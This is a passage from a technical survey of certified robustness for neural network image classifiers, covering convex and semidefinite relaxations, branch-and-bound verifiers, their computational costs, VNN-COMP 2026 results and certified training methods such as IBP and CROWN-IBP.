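This calculation is the same as the previous one and gives the same bound. The factor u/(u − ℓ) is the slope of the chord, and α is the slope of the line below the ReLU. Wong and Kolter always choose α = u/(u − ℓ), which makes the backward pass linear, so matrix multiplication can process many units together. They compute ℓ and u in the same way, one layer at a time. For the lower bound on s, their choice sets α to ½ and gives a bound of −1, while α = 0 gives the exact answer.

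The certificate can be computed without the image's label. If the bound shows that the network predicts the same class throughout the cube around an image, the image can't be an adversarial version, within ε, of another image that the network classifies correctly. Wong and Kolter propose flagging every image that fails this check, which would catch every adversarial example within that radius but also flag some ordinary images.

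### The semidefinite relaxation

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) bounds how fast a network's scores can change as the input changes, instead of bounding the values of its units. The method applies to networks with one hidden layer. Let f be the wrong class's score minus the correct class's score, W the first-layer weights, and v the difference between the two classes' output weights.

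1. Integrating the gradient along the line from x to an altered input shows that f can rise by at most ε times the largest ℓ1 norm of its gradient in the cube.
2. The gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)q, where q lists the slopes of the hidden units. For ReLUs each slope is 0 or 1. The relaxation allows every q with entries between 0 and 1, including combinations that no input produces.
3. The ℓ1 norm of a vector is its largest dot product with any vector t that has entries between −1 and 1. The increase in f is therefore at most ε times the maximum of tᵀWᵀdiag(v)q over t and q.
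4. This maximum is still hard to compute, and it resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph in two. Put q = (1 + p)/2, so that all the unknowns in t and p lie between −1 and 1. Then replace each unknown number, and the constant 1, with a vector of length at most 1, and replace products with dot products. Ordinary numbers are the special case in which all the vectors lie on one line, so the maximum can't fall. The result is a semidefinite programme, which is convex.

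For the toy network, the expression in step 3 is t1(q1 + q2) + t2(q1 − q2), which is at most 2. Steps 1 to 3 therefore lose nothing in this example. Step 4 rewrites the expression as

t1 + ½[p1(t1 + t2) + p2(t1 − t2)].

With vectors, we can make t1 and t2 perpendicular and of length 1. Then t1 + t2 and t1 − t2 both have length √2. If p1 and p2 point along them, the square bracket equals 2√2. The first term is at most 1, so the total is 1 + √2, or about 2.41, and no other choice of vectors does better.

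### Which methods certify the origin

The table compares the bounds for three values of c. A method certifies the origin when c is greater than its bound on s.

| Method | Upper bound on s | c = 2.5 | c = 3.5 | c = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2 | Certified | Certified | Certified |
| Semidefinite relaxation | 2.41 | Certified | Certified | Certified |
| Triangle linear programme | 3 | Undecided | Certified | Certified |
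| CROWN, DeepPoly or dual network | 3 | Undecided | Certified | Certified |
| IBP | 4 | Undecided | Undecided | Certified |

The same bounds also limit the worst-case loss. Melis and colleagues write cross-entropy as log(1 + Σe⁻ᵐ), where m runs over the margins against each wrong class. This falls as any margin rises, so putting in a lower bound for every margin gives an upper bound on the loss. At c = 4.5, IBP bounds the loss by 0.47 and the triangle relaxation by 0.20, and the true worst-case loss is 0.08. Both bounds are below log 2, which agrees with the table. (With several wrong classes this step can add slack of its own, because the smallest margins may occur at different inputs.)

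Raghunathan and colleagues point out that neither the semidefinite relaxation nor the triangle relaxation gives a tighter bound in every case. For example, a single unit ReLU(x − 5) with x between −1 and 1 is always inactive, so IBP and the triangle relaxation both give exactly 0. The semidefinite relaxation allows any slope from 0 to 1 regardless of the input, and gives 1. Its bound on the increase in f depends only on the weights and the radius, so it can't account for which units are stable around a particular image.

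### The first certified results on MNIST

Wong and Kolter worked independently of Raghunathan and colleagues at about the same time. Both groups used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 on MNIST, and each trained its networks to make its own bound small.

Raghunathan and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer of 500 units. It classified 95.8% of unaltered test images correctly, and the semidefinite bound certified a robust accuracy of 65%. Its accuracy under PGD was about 84%, so its true robust accuracy was somewhere between 65% and about 84%.

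Wong and Kolter's method also works for deeper networks and for convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Their MNIST network had two convolutional layers with 16 and 32 channels, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 units and the ten outputs. The network had about 4,800 ReLUs, and they called it by far the largest verified network to date. They used the same architecture for clothing images and house numbers, and a single layer of 500 units to recognise human activities.

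| Dataset | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 98.20% | 95.89% | 94.18% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.1 | 78.27% | 68.37% | 65.47% |
| Human activity | 0.05 | 92.20% | 78.48% | 78.10% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.01 | 79.62% | 66.26% | 59.33% |

For SVHN, the paper's text gives a certified accuracy of 57.91%, 1.4 points below the figure in its results table. The MNIST results place true robust accuracy within a range of only 1.71 points. With ordinary training, the same architecture classified 18.32% of test images correctly under PGD attack, and the bound certified none.

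The difference between 65% and 94% comes largely from the networks. Wong and Kolter also trained a network with Raghunathan and colleagues' 500-unit architecture, and the comparison is much closer:

| Network with 500 hidden units | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by semidefinite bound | Certified by dual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the semidefinite bound | 85% | 65% | 1% |
| Trained on the dual-network bound | 78% | 7% | 74% |

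Each bound is nearly useless on the network trained for the other, even though both networks are fairly robust to PGD attacks. The two methods' ranking on the toy network is therefore weak evidence of how they rank on trained networks.

### How the cost grows

For a fully connected network with L layers of n units each, a prediction takes about Ln² multiplications. IBP takes about twice as many because it multiplies by both W and |W|. It needs to store only two numbers per unit. CROWN-IBP adds a backward pass for each wrong class, so it needs 9 extra passes for ten classes and 999 for a thousand.

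The full versions of CROWN and DeepPoly run a backward pass from every hidden unit. For a network with L layers of n units each, this takes on the order of L²n³ multiplications, so doubling the width requires about eight times as many, and doubling the depth about four times as many. For ten layers of 1,000 units and ten classes, IBP takes about 20 million multiplications, CROWN-IBP about 110 million, and the full method tens of billions.

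Wong and Kolter's algorithm needs one pass for each input dimension and one for each unstable unit. Training their network on MNIST, which has 784 input dimensions, took five hours on one GPU, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training. They considered the method completely infeasible for ImageNet, which has 150,528 input dimensions, without further approximations.

Unlike the linear programme, the semidefinite relaxation depends only on the weights, not the image, so it needs solving only once for each pair of classes. Raghunathan and colleagues report about ten minutes per pair, or around eight hours for the 45 pairs of digits. A thousand classes have 499,500 pairs, which at the same speed would take more than nine years, even for 500 hidden units. The unknown matrix has a row and a column for every input dimension and every hidden unit. On MNIST it is 1,285 × 1,285, but ImageNet inputs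 would make it over 150,000 × 150,000. As with the linear programme, any dual point gives a valid bound, and the dual values from the end of training gave bounds almost as good as the full solution.

Memory is often the tighter limit for backward substitution. It must store a matrix of coefficients that expresses every unit in one layer in terms of the units in an earlier layer. VGG-16, a common network for ImageNet, has 3.2 million units in each of its first two layers. A full matrix between these layers would have about 10¹³ entries and take up about 41 terabytes in 32-bit arithmetic.

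Most of those entries are zero, because a convolutional unit depends only on a small window of the previous layer. In VGG-16's second layer, each unit has 576 inputs, so a verifier that stores only the windows needs about 7 gigabytes. *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains how this structure changes during the backward pass. A convolution uses the same weights at every position, so its coefficients need very little memory. Multiplying them by the slopes of the ReLUs, which differ from unit to unit, makes the coefficients differ between positions too. Each further convolution then widens the windows.

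### What GPU tools can process in 2026

Singh and colleagues built Scepter, a tool that finds the pattern of zeros and shared values once for each architecture, before computing any bounds. The GPU then runs a fixed series of numerical operations without waiting for the CPU to select the next one. They measured the time per image on one GPU with 80 GB of memory. The residual networks below classify CIFAR-10 images.

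| Network | ReLU units | IBP | CROWN-IBP | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.56 million | 0.08 s | 0.09 s | 8.4 s |
| ResNet34 | 0.97 million | 0.12 s | 0.13 s | 45 s |
| ResNet50 | 2.9 million | 0.13 s | 0.16 s | 190 s |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 13.6 million | 2.4 s | 2.4 s | 909 s |

IBP and CROWN-IBP are now practical at this size, and not only in Scepter. The older library auto_LiRPA ran CROWN-IBP on VGG-16 in 3.0 seconds. But the four other DeepPoly implementations that Singh and colleagues tested all failed on ResNet50 and VGG-16. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branching, ran out of memory on ResNet50 and out of time on VGG-16. Scepter's developers ran these tests themselves, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per run, which Scepter's VGG-16 run only just met. At 190 seconds per image, bounding ResNet50 on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images would take 22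 days on one GPU.

A verifier can save much of this time if IBP already proves that many units are stable, since those units don't need a backward pass. BoxPoly, a variant of DeepPoly, skips the backward pass for these units. In Singh and colleagues' tests, it cut the time for ResNet34 from 45 seconds to 0.3 seconds, but for ResNet50 only from 190 to 99 seconds. The ResNet34 was trained with DiffAI, a certified training method, and the ResNet50 with PGD. The ResNet34 test also used a radius 25 times larger, which would normally make more units unstable. The time for bound propagation therefore depends on how the network was trained as well as on its size.

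The radii for the two largest networks were tiny, at 0.00004 for ResNet50 and 0.000075 for VGG-16. If pixels run from 0 to 1, these are about a hundredth and a fiftieth of the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is nearly 800 times the ResNet50 radius. The timings show that a GPU can now run the full backward calculation on networks with millions of units, but they don't show that the resulting bounds would certify anything at a useful radius.

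## Certifying networks that were only adversarially trained

A verifier can be run on any network after PGD training, but it usually certifies few images or none unless the network is small. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) calls it a known observation that certified robustness usually stays low after adversarial training, whichever relaxation is used. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned methods that train on a mixture of an attack loss and a computed bound. They avoided settings that amount to plain adversarial training, because these give high clean accuracy but extremely low certified accuracy.

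On networks small enough to check exactly, loose bounds explain much of this low certified accuracy.

### Why the bounds are loose

A relaxation loses precision at every unstable ReLU. If the unit's input z has bounds ℓ and u, the gap between the chord and the ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it is u|ℓ|/(u − ℓ). For bounds of ±0.1, the gap is 0.05. A unit with this gap and a weight of 0.1 in the margin can reduce the lower bound on the margin by 0.005. Together, 500 such units can reduce it by 2.5, enough to prevent a proof for an image whose true smallest margin is 2.

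Depth makes this worse, because ℓ and u are exact only in the first hidden layer and get looser with each layer after it. Looser bounds make more units unstable and enlarge the triangles of units that were already unstable. If each layer widened the intervals by an unnecessary 10%, they would be 6.7 times too wide after twenty layers.

Adversarial training does not directly prevent this, because its loss depends only on the network's outputs at the points the attack reaches, while the bounds also depend on how the weights produce those outputs. Suppose we add two copies of h1 to the toy network and give them weights k and −k in the wrong class's score. The copies cancel, so the network's outputs and its loss under any attack stay the same. But the triangle relaxation treats the copies as separate units. At the input (1, −1) both copies receive 0, and the relaxation allows one to output 1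 while the other outputs 0. The linear programme's bound on s therefore rises from 3 to 3 + k, although the true maximum is still 2.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that relies on the same effect. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network as an equivalent one with more unstable units, which makes the same property harder to prove.

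### The convex relaxation barrier

In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) worked out how much a better relaxation could help. They considered all methods that relax each activation function separately, given bounds ℓ and u on its input, including IBP, CROWN, DeepPoly and Wong and Kolter's dual network. For ReLUs, the tightest such method is the triangle linear programme, with every ℓ and u also computed by solving a linear programme exactly.

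Duality doesn't overcome this limit, which Salman and colleagues called a convex relaxation barrier. They proved that the Lagrangian dual of the original, unrelaxed problem has the same optimal value as the best layer-wise relaxation. Their framework doesn't cover the semidefinite relaxation.

To measure the barrier, they solved the tightest version on real networks. Each image requires solving two linear programmes for every hidden unit and one for every wrong class. The experiments used a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of CPU time. The table gives accuracies, converted from error rates, for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each. The exact solver had an hour per image, and images it didn't finish count as uncertified.

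| Training | ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by exact solver | Certified by best layer-wise relaxation | Certified by Wong and Kolter's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 46.63% | 5.96% | 2.05% | 0.61% |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 93.94% | 88.62% | 76.71% | 66.91% |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 84.14% | 65.63% | 38.41% | 28.66% |
| On Wong and Kolter's bound | 0.1 | 86.61% | 85.55% | 82.76% | 81.68% |

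For the adversarially trained network at radius 0.1, the best relaxation certifies about ten percentage points more of the test images than Wong and Kolter's fast method, but this is still 46 points below the network's accuracy under PGD. For at least 27% of the test images, the exact solver proved robustness where the best relaxation could not, so the failure to certify those images came entirely from the relaxation.

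Adversarial training makes small networks easier to certify than ordinary training does. At radius 0.05, the best relaxation certifies 77% of images for the adversarially trained network and 2% for the ordinary one. Part of that difference is because the adversarially trained network is robust on more images. Its bounds are still much looser than those for the network trained on Wong and Kolter's bound, where the best relaxation comes within three points of the exact answer.

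Salman and colleagues also tested convolutional networks, using ten images from each dataset. For each image, they compared the largest radius a relaxation could certify with the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example. On MNIST, the PGD radius was 1.5 to 5 times larger for ordinary and adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times larger for all networks. Some of this gap may be due to PGD missing closer adversarial examples.

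### Relaxations that pass the barrier

The triangle treats a ReLU as a function of one number, z. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gives a tighter relaxation that still handles one unit at a time but treats its output as a function of all the inputs to the unit. In the toy network, h1 is the larger of 0 and x1 + x2. Since x1 is at most 1 and x2 is at least −1, neither of these exceeds 1 + x2. In the same way, h2 is at most 1 − x2. Adding the two inequalities gives

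s = h1 + h2 ≤ (1 + x2) + (1 − x2) = 2,

which is exact, whereas the chords gave 3. The difference is clearest at (1, −1), where the chord allows h1 to be 1 but the new inequality correctly forces it to be 0.

A unit with many inputs can have exponentially many such inequalities, so a practical method adds only the ones it needs. In the paper's experiments, a bound-propagation algorithm that works this way outperformed the strongest possible method limited by the barrier.

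Multi-neuron relaxations instead constrain several units together. In the toy network, the inputs to the two ReLUs are z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2. Over the square, the pairs (z1, z2) fill the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. On this diamond, the ReLU outputs h1 and h2 always satisfy h1 + h2 ≤ 2, and adding this constraint again gives the exact bound.

For any network with one hidden layer, the tightest joint relaxation of all the hidden units is the convex hull of their outputs, which gives the exact smallest margin. Computing this hull is intractable for a wide layer, so practical methods relax small groups of units together. According to Jovanović and colleagues, even these methods required too much computation to be practical.

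Relaxing each layer in turn is not exact for networks with two hidden layers, however many units are relaxed together. Let the input x lie between −1 and 1, and let the first layer compute h1 = ReLU(x) and h2 = ReLU(−x). At least one of these is always zero, so their minimum is always zero. A second layer can compute this minimum as h1 − ReLU(h1 − h2). The first layer can output (1, 0) and (0, 1), so any convex set that contains all its outputs also contains their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), where the minimum is 0.5. Any method that encloses the first layer's outputs in a convex set before handling the second layer therefore gives an upper bound of at least 0.5, although the true maximum is 0.

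One could relax both layers together, but a deeper network can have the same problem in later layers. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* points out that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is no easier than the original verification problem.

### A semidefinite relaxation for convolutional networks

The semidefinite relaxation avoids the layer-wise barrier because it can account for interactions between units in the same layer. Standard solvers could handle it only for small, fully connected networks. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) extended it to convolutional networks trained without a verifier.

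The method uses the fact that h = ReLU(z) exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ z and h(h − z) ≤ 0. Given the first two conditions, the last forces h to equal either 0 or z. For each condition, the method adds a penalty to the attacker's objective, weighted by a non-negative multiplier. The real network satisfies all the conditions, so for any choice of multipliers the maximum of the new objective is at least the true maximum. The multipliers that make this maximum smallest give the semidefinite bound.

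Earlier work used interior-point solvers, whose memory use grows with the fourth power of the number of units. For a network with 10,000 units, they would need about 10 petabytes of memory. Dathathri and colleagues improved the multipliers with gradient steps instead. Each step requires the smallest eigenvalue of a very large matrix. They approximated this eigenvalue by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector. Forward and backward passes through the network can do this multiplication without storing the matrix, so memory use grows only linearly with the number of units. At the end, they calculated the eigenvalue exactly to make the certificate valid, which takes about five minutes on a large convolutional network.

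They tested 500 images per network. The table compares their results with the triangle linear programme.

| Network | Hidden units | Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Accuracy under PGD | Certified by linear programme | Certified by semidefinite method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Adv | about 1,000 | MNIST, 0.1 | 93.4% | 26.6% | 91.0% |
| CNN-A-Adv | about 10,000 | MNIST, 0.1 | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| CNN-A-Mix | about 10,000 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
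| CNN-B-Adv | about 20,000 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

The linear programme certified only 0.4% of the images for the convolutional MNIST network, although at least 87.8% were robust. A low certified fraction therefore does not show that a network is vulnerable.

The semidefinite method does less well on larger networks. On CNN-B-Adv, which has about 2 million parameters compared with about 200,000 for CNN-A, it certified only about half of the images that survived PGD. Dathathri and colleagues report that the gap between PGD accuracy and certified accuracy grew further with network size in preliminary experiments. The gap also depends on training. It was 31 points for CNN-B-Adv and 16 for a CNN-B trained differently. Verification took up to three hours per instance on a GPU, and the CIFAR-10 radius was only a quarter of the customary 8/255.

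### Branch and bound

A verifier can also tighten its bounds by splitting the problem into cases, a procedure called branch and bound. It picks an unstable ReLU and splits the inputs into those for which the unit is active and those for which it is inactive. The unit is linear in each case, so it no longer needs a relaxation. The verifier computes a bound for each case, discards the cases it can certify, and splits the others again. If no cases are left, the image is certified. If every unit in a case is fixed, the case is an ordinary linear programme, and its solution is a real input that the verifier can check. The procedure is complete if it has enough time.

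In the toy network, three cases are enough to reduce the bound on s from 3 to the exact value of 2:

- **h1 inactive.** Only h2 contributes to the score, and its chord gives s ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 ≤ 2.
- **Both active.** Here s = 2x1, which is at most 2.
- **h1 active and h2 inactive.** Here s = x1 + x2, which is at most 2.

The second split is necessary because the bound is still 3 when h1 is active and h2 is undecided. The first case doesn't need splitting, which leaves three cases instead of four. If c is 2.5, all three have a margin of at least 0.5, so branch and bound certifies the origin, which the linear programme could not do. If c is 1.5, the second case leads to the adversarial example at (1, 0).

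Branch and bound is fast when it can discard most cases early. With loose bounds, it must split many units before it can discard anything. Splitting 40 units in every combination produces about a trillion cases, and a network with 20,000 ReLUs can easily have more than 40 unstable units.

The verifier α,β-CROWN combines this search with CROWN's linear bounds, which a GPU can compute for many cases at once. The α in its name refers to the slopes of the lines below the unstable ReLUs, which the verifier adjusts by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. In the toy network, the choice of these slopes determined whether the lower bound on s was −2 or 0.

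The β refers to multipliers that enforce the conditions defining each case. Suppose again that we want a lower bound on s, and take the case where both units are active. Then s = 2x1, which can be as low as −2 on the whole square. But both units are inactive at points such as (−1, 0), where this minimum occurs, so these points don't belong to the case. Within the case, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are non-negative, so for any β1 and β2 that are at least zero,

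s ≥ 2x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2).

With β1 = β2 = 1, the right-hand side is 0 everywhere, which is the exact minimum. The verifier therefore enforces the conditions without a linear-programme solver. It can also tighten the relaxation by adding extra inequalities, called cutting planes, and for smaller networks it can use a mixed-integer solver.

Some verifiers split the input region instead of the ReLUs. They bound the same network many times over smaller regions, so faster bound propagation helps. Singh and colleagues ran the same splitting procedure with Scepter and with auto_LiRPA, and Scepter proved 68 properties that auto_LiRPA timed out on, each within 25 seconds. Input splitting works best on networks with few inputs, because halving the range of each input once gives 32 regions for a network with five inputs but 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

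### Network sizes and time limits at VNN-COMP 2026

α,β-CROWN came first in the 2026 verification competition, which runs the tools under a common time limit. Vibecheck came second. It uses many of the same techniques, and its developers built it over two months with an AI coding assistant.

The largest network, the ImageNet classifier VGG-16, has 138 million parameters. The competition had 18 instances for it, with an average time limit of 20 minutes. In some, the attacker may change only one pixel, so a proof for one of those is weak evidence of robustness when every pixel can change. Another benchmark includes networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, which makes them much easier to analyse than an image classifier of the same size.

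The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet classifiers are residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and verification is limited to 100 seconds per image. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both benchmarks and used CROWN bounds to train the CIFAR-100 networks. It also supplied two vision transformers for CIFAR-10, one trained only with PGD and the other with PGD and a small IBP term. The team cut the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible, so each transformer has fewer than 80,000 parameters. The one trained only with PGD has two layers and classifies 59.78% of unaltered images correctly. The competition tests it at a radius of 1/255, also with a limit of 100 seconds.

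The share of instances that a tool solves on such benchmarks is not a certified accuracy. For the transformers, the team removed images on which PGD found an adversarial example and images that a simple CROWN-like method could certify. Only the harder cases remain, and almost none has a known counterexample.

Ladner and colleagues report results on complete test sets for a benchmark of networks trained to be verifiable. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN decided 95% of 60,000 verification tasks across six of these networks. The table shows the four CIFAR-10 networks, each with seven layers.

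| Network | ℓ∞ radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| Standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| Wide | 8/255 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

Even these networks can be hard to verify. The wide network at 2/255 has a lower certified accuracy than the narrower one, but it may be more robust. If all the images that timed out were robust, its accuracy would be 74.61%, compared with 72.62% for the narrower network. Across all six networks, verification timed out 2,994 times, using almost 35 days of computation without a result.

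On Melis and colleagues' adversarially trained network, which also has seven layers, the verifier certified none of the ten CIFAR-10 images tested at 8/255 within the same time limit. On the networks trained to be verifiable, α,β-CROWN left fewer than 2% of images undecided at that radius. The experiments differ in other ways, and ten images is a small sample, but training seems to affect the outcome far more than any improvement in the verifier has so far.

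The results for small adversarially trained networks therefore give little reason to expect useful certificates for the largest ones. The top network on the RobustBench list in May 2026 has about 180 times as many parameters as CNN-B, and its 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack is for a radius four times as large. It may well be robust on most of the images on which the attack fails. But the methods above would have to prove this at that size and radius, and even on CNN-B-Adv the semidefinite method failed to certify about half of the images on which the attack failed.

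## Training on the upper bound, alone and mixed with attacks

Verifiers can rarely certify an adversarially trained network, because adversarial training does little to keep the bounds tight. Certified training includes the bounds in the loss. For each training image, it computes a lower bound on the margin against every wrong class and evaluates the cross-entropy at those margins. The resulting verified loss, L_ver, is never below the true worst-case loss, so a value below log 2 certifies the image. Training lowers the average L_ver by gradient descent on the weights.

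The two-unit network shows how this differs from PGD training. The correct class's score is fixed at c = 1.5, and the wrong class's score is s = a1h1 + a2h2, with both output weights starting at 1. PGD could get stuck at a point where both hidden units were inactive, and the training step then left the weights unchanged. For positive weights, the IBP bound on s is 2a1 + 2a2. Its gradient with respect to the weights is (2, 2) wherever an attack would end, so a training step on L_ver always reduces both weights.

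Training on the bound also removes structure that only makes proofs harder. The previous section added two copies of h1 with weights k and −k. These cancel in the real network, so adversarial training gives no reason to change k. But IBP treats the copies as independent, so they raise its bound by 2k, and training on that bound shrinks k towards zero.

The drawback is that the other weights shrink too far. The origin is robust once a1 and a2 are both below 0.75, but IBP can't prove it until they average less than 0.375. Suppose an image at (1.8, 0) belongs to the other class, so s should exceed 1.5 there. If both weights are just below 0.75, s is about 2.7 and the prediction is correct, but if both are just below 0.375, s drops to about 1.35 and the network misclassifies the unaltered image.

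### IBP training and its schedule

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained much larger networks than earlier work had by using IBP for the bound. Their loss is

L = κ · L_clean + (1 − κ) · L_ver,

where L_clean is the ordinary cross-entropy on the unaltered image. They change both κ and the radius ε during training. The mixing weight κ starts at 1 and falls gradually to ½. The radius starts at 0, where the interval is a single point and L_ver equals L_clean, and rises slowly to its final value. That final value can be larger than the radius used in testing, which they found helps on new images.

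They describe this ramp-up of ε as necessary. The likely reason is that intervals widen with depth. If every layer multiplied the radius of the intervals by ten, as in the earlier example of a unit with 100 inputs, a radius of 8/255 would grow to about 31,000 after six layers. A loss computed from bounds that far apart contains almost no information about the image, and the easiest way to lower it is probably to shrink all the weights until the network gives every image the same scores. Starting from a small radius lets the network learn to classify images before the radius grows.

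Gowal and colleagues measured certified accuracy with an exact solver, limited to ten minutes per image, and used a linear programme for images that timed out. Training with IBP raised the best certified accuracy for a single network from 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The earlier methods used tighter bounds than IBP, which is very loose on an ordinary network, but Gowal and colleagues found that the network adapts during training until the IBP bound is tight.

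*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training methods by Mao, Balauca and Vechev, reports that certified networks have sparser activations, which is one sign of this adaptation. A ReLU that stays inactive under every allowed change to the input outputs zero, so it adds no slack to the bound.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original method needed hundreds of epochs of ramp-up. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened the ramp-up with batch normalisation, smaller initial weights, and a penalty on intervals that grow from layer to layer. Most recent methods build on these changes and also raise ε exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up, then linearly, so that it stays small for longer.

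### Why tighter bounds often train worse

CROWN-IBP, which adds a backward pass to IBP, gives a tighter bound in the toy network. If both output weights equal a, CROWN-IBP bounds s by 3a, compared with 4a for IBP, so CROWN-IBP certifies the origin once a is below 0.5. When a is just below 0.5, s is still about 1.8 at (1.8, 0), so the network also classifies the other image correctly. This suggests that training on tighter bounds should give better networks.

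The published CROWN-IBP method, however, phases out the tighter bound during training. Its verified loss weights CROWN-IBP bounds by β and plain IBP bounds by 1 − β. As ε rises, β falls from 1 to 0, so the network finishes training on IBP alone.

Training on tighter bounds throughout usually gives worse results, which Jovanović and colleagues call the paradox of certified training. They trained the same convolutional networks on five relaxations and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. They measured tightness separately, on an ordinary MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius.

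| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified on MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 3.00 | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | Out of memory |

The second method, hBox, uses IBP's constant bounds for unstable ReLUs but keeps exact linear formulas for everything else. Its bounds are provably tighter than IBP's, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. If training always found the best weights, hBox would do at least as well as IBP. It scored lower because gradient descent found worse weights with it.

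Jovanović and colleagues propose two reasons. The first is that some bounds jump as the weights change. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU from below with the line 0 if the range of its input z extends at least as far below zero as above it, and with the line z otherwise. Consider a unit ReLU(x + w), with x between −1 and 1. If w is slightly negative, CROWN uses the line 0 and gets a lower bound of 0, which is exact. If w is slightly positive, it uses the line z, whose minimum is w − 1, or nearly −1. The bound drops by 1 as w crosses zero, but the gradient just before the drop is zero, so gradient descent has no information about the drop. The bounds from hBox and CROWN-IBP also have jumps, while those from IBP and from Wong and Kolter's relaxation are continuous.

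The second reason is sensitivity, meaning how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights move by δ in a fixed direction, the IBP bounds are piecewise linear in δ. Wong and Kolter's relaxation and CROWN multiply by the slope u/(u − ℓ), a ratio of quantities that depend on the weights, so their bounds become more complicated with each layer. For three hidden layers of 100 units, the formula that Jovanović and colleagues derive allows ratios of polynomials of degree up to 18 million. The actual degree may be lower, but functions of this kind can have many local optima where gradient descent stops.

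One of their experiments tests the effect of jumps fairly directly. They trained the MNIST network on looser versions of IBP that widen each interval by ω at both ends before every ReLU. Certified accuracy fell from 85.4% at ω = 0.01 to 80.0% at ω = 1 and 13.4% at ω = 5, so tightness does matter when nothing else changes. They then varied the widening between 0 and ω in a sawtooth pattern, which makes the bounds tighter but discontinuous. At ω = 1, a pattern with few jumps gave 81.8%, slightly better than constant widening, but a pattern with a thousand times the frequency gave 57.0%. At ω = 0.01, where the jumps are tiny, the frequency made almost no difference.

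They also tried to fix the tighter relaxations. For example, always using the same line below an unstable ReLU removes the jumps that occur when CROWN switches lines, but introduces new ones elsewhere. Improving one property often made another worse, and none of the modified relaxations outperformed IBP.

All of these experiments used large radii, 0.3 on the two simpler datasets and 8/255 on the others. The paradox seems weaker at small radii. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned the share of CROWN-IBP bounds remaining at the end of training, the best networks used almost none at 8/255 and more at 2/255. At 2/255, tuned CROWN-IBP also beat tuned IBP by about five points of certified accuracy.

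### The cost in clean accuracy

Pure IBP training gives much lower clean accuracy than PGD training. Melis and colleagues compare the two on the same seven-layer architecture, taking the IBP figures from *CTBENCH*. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy falls from 88.67% with PGD to 67.49% with IBP at 2/255, and from 73.55% to 48.51% at 8/255. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, it falls from 46.78% to 26.77%.

Clean accuracy is also an upper limit on certified accuracy, so at 8/255 even a perfect verifier couldn't raise the IBP network above 48.51%.

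The toy example suggests that much of this drawback comes from minimizing a bound that overestimates the worst-case loss. PGD training minimizes an underestimate of that loss, and the more recent methods aim for an estimate between the two.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

An early combination was COLT, published by Balunović and Vechev in 2020. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2023) describes it as running the attack inside the network instead of on the pixels. COLT encloses a hidden layer's possible values in a convex set, then searches that set for the point with the highest loss. In the toy network, if the set were IBP's square, the search would end at h1 = h2 = 2, where s = 4, although no allowed input produces those values. Training on such points makes the later layers robust to the slack in the relaxation as well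 as to real attacks. COLT and similar methods did well at small radii, with the help of stronger verifiers, but less well in other settings.

TAPS, a later method, also splits the network by layer. Melis and colleagues explain that it uses IBP for the first part and PGD for the rest, so that PGD's underestimate partly offsets IBP's overestimate.

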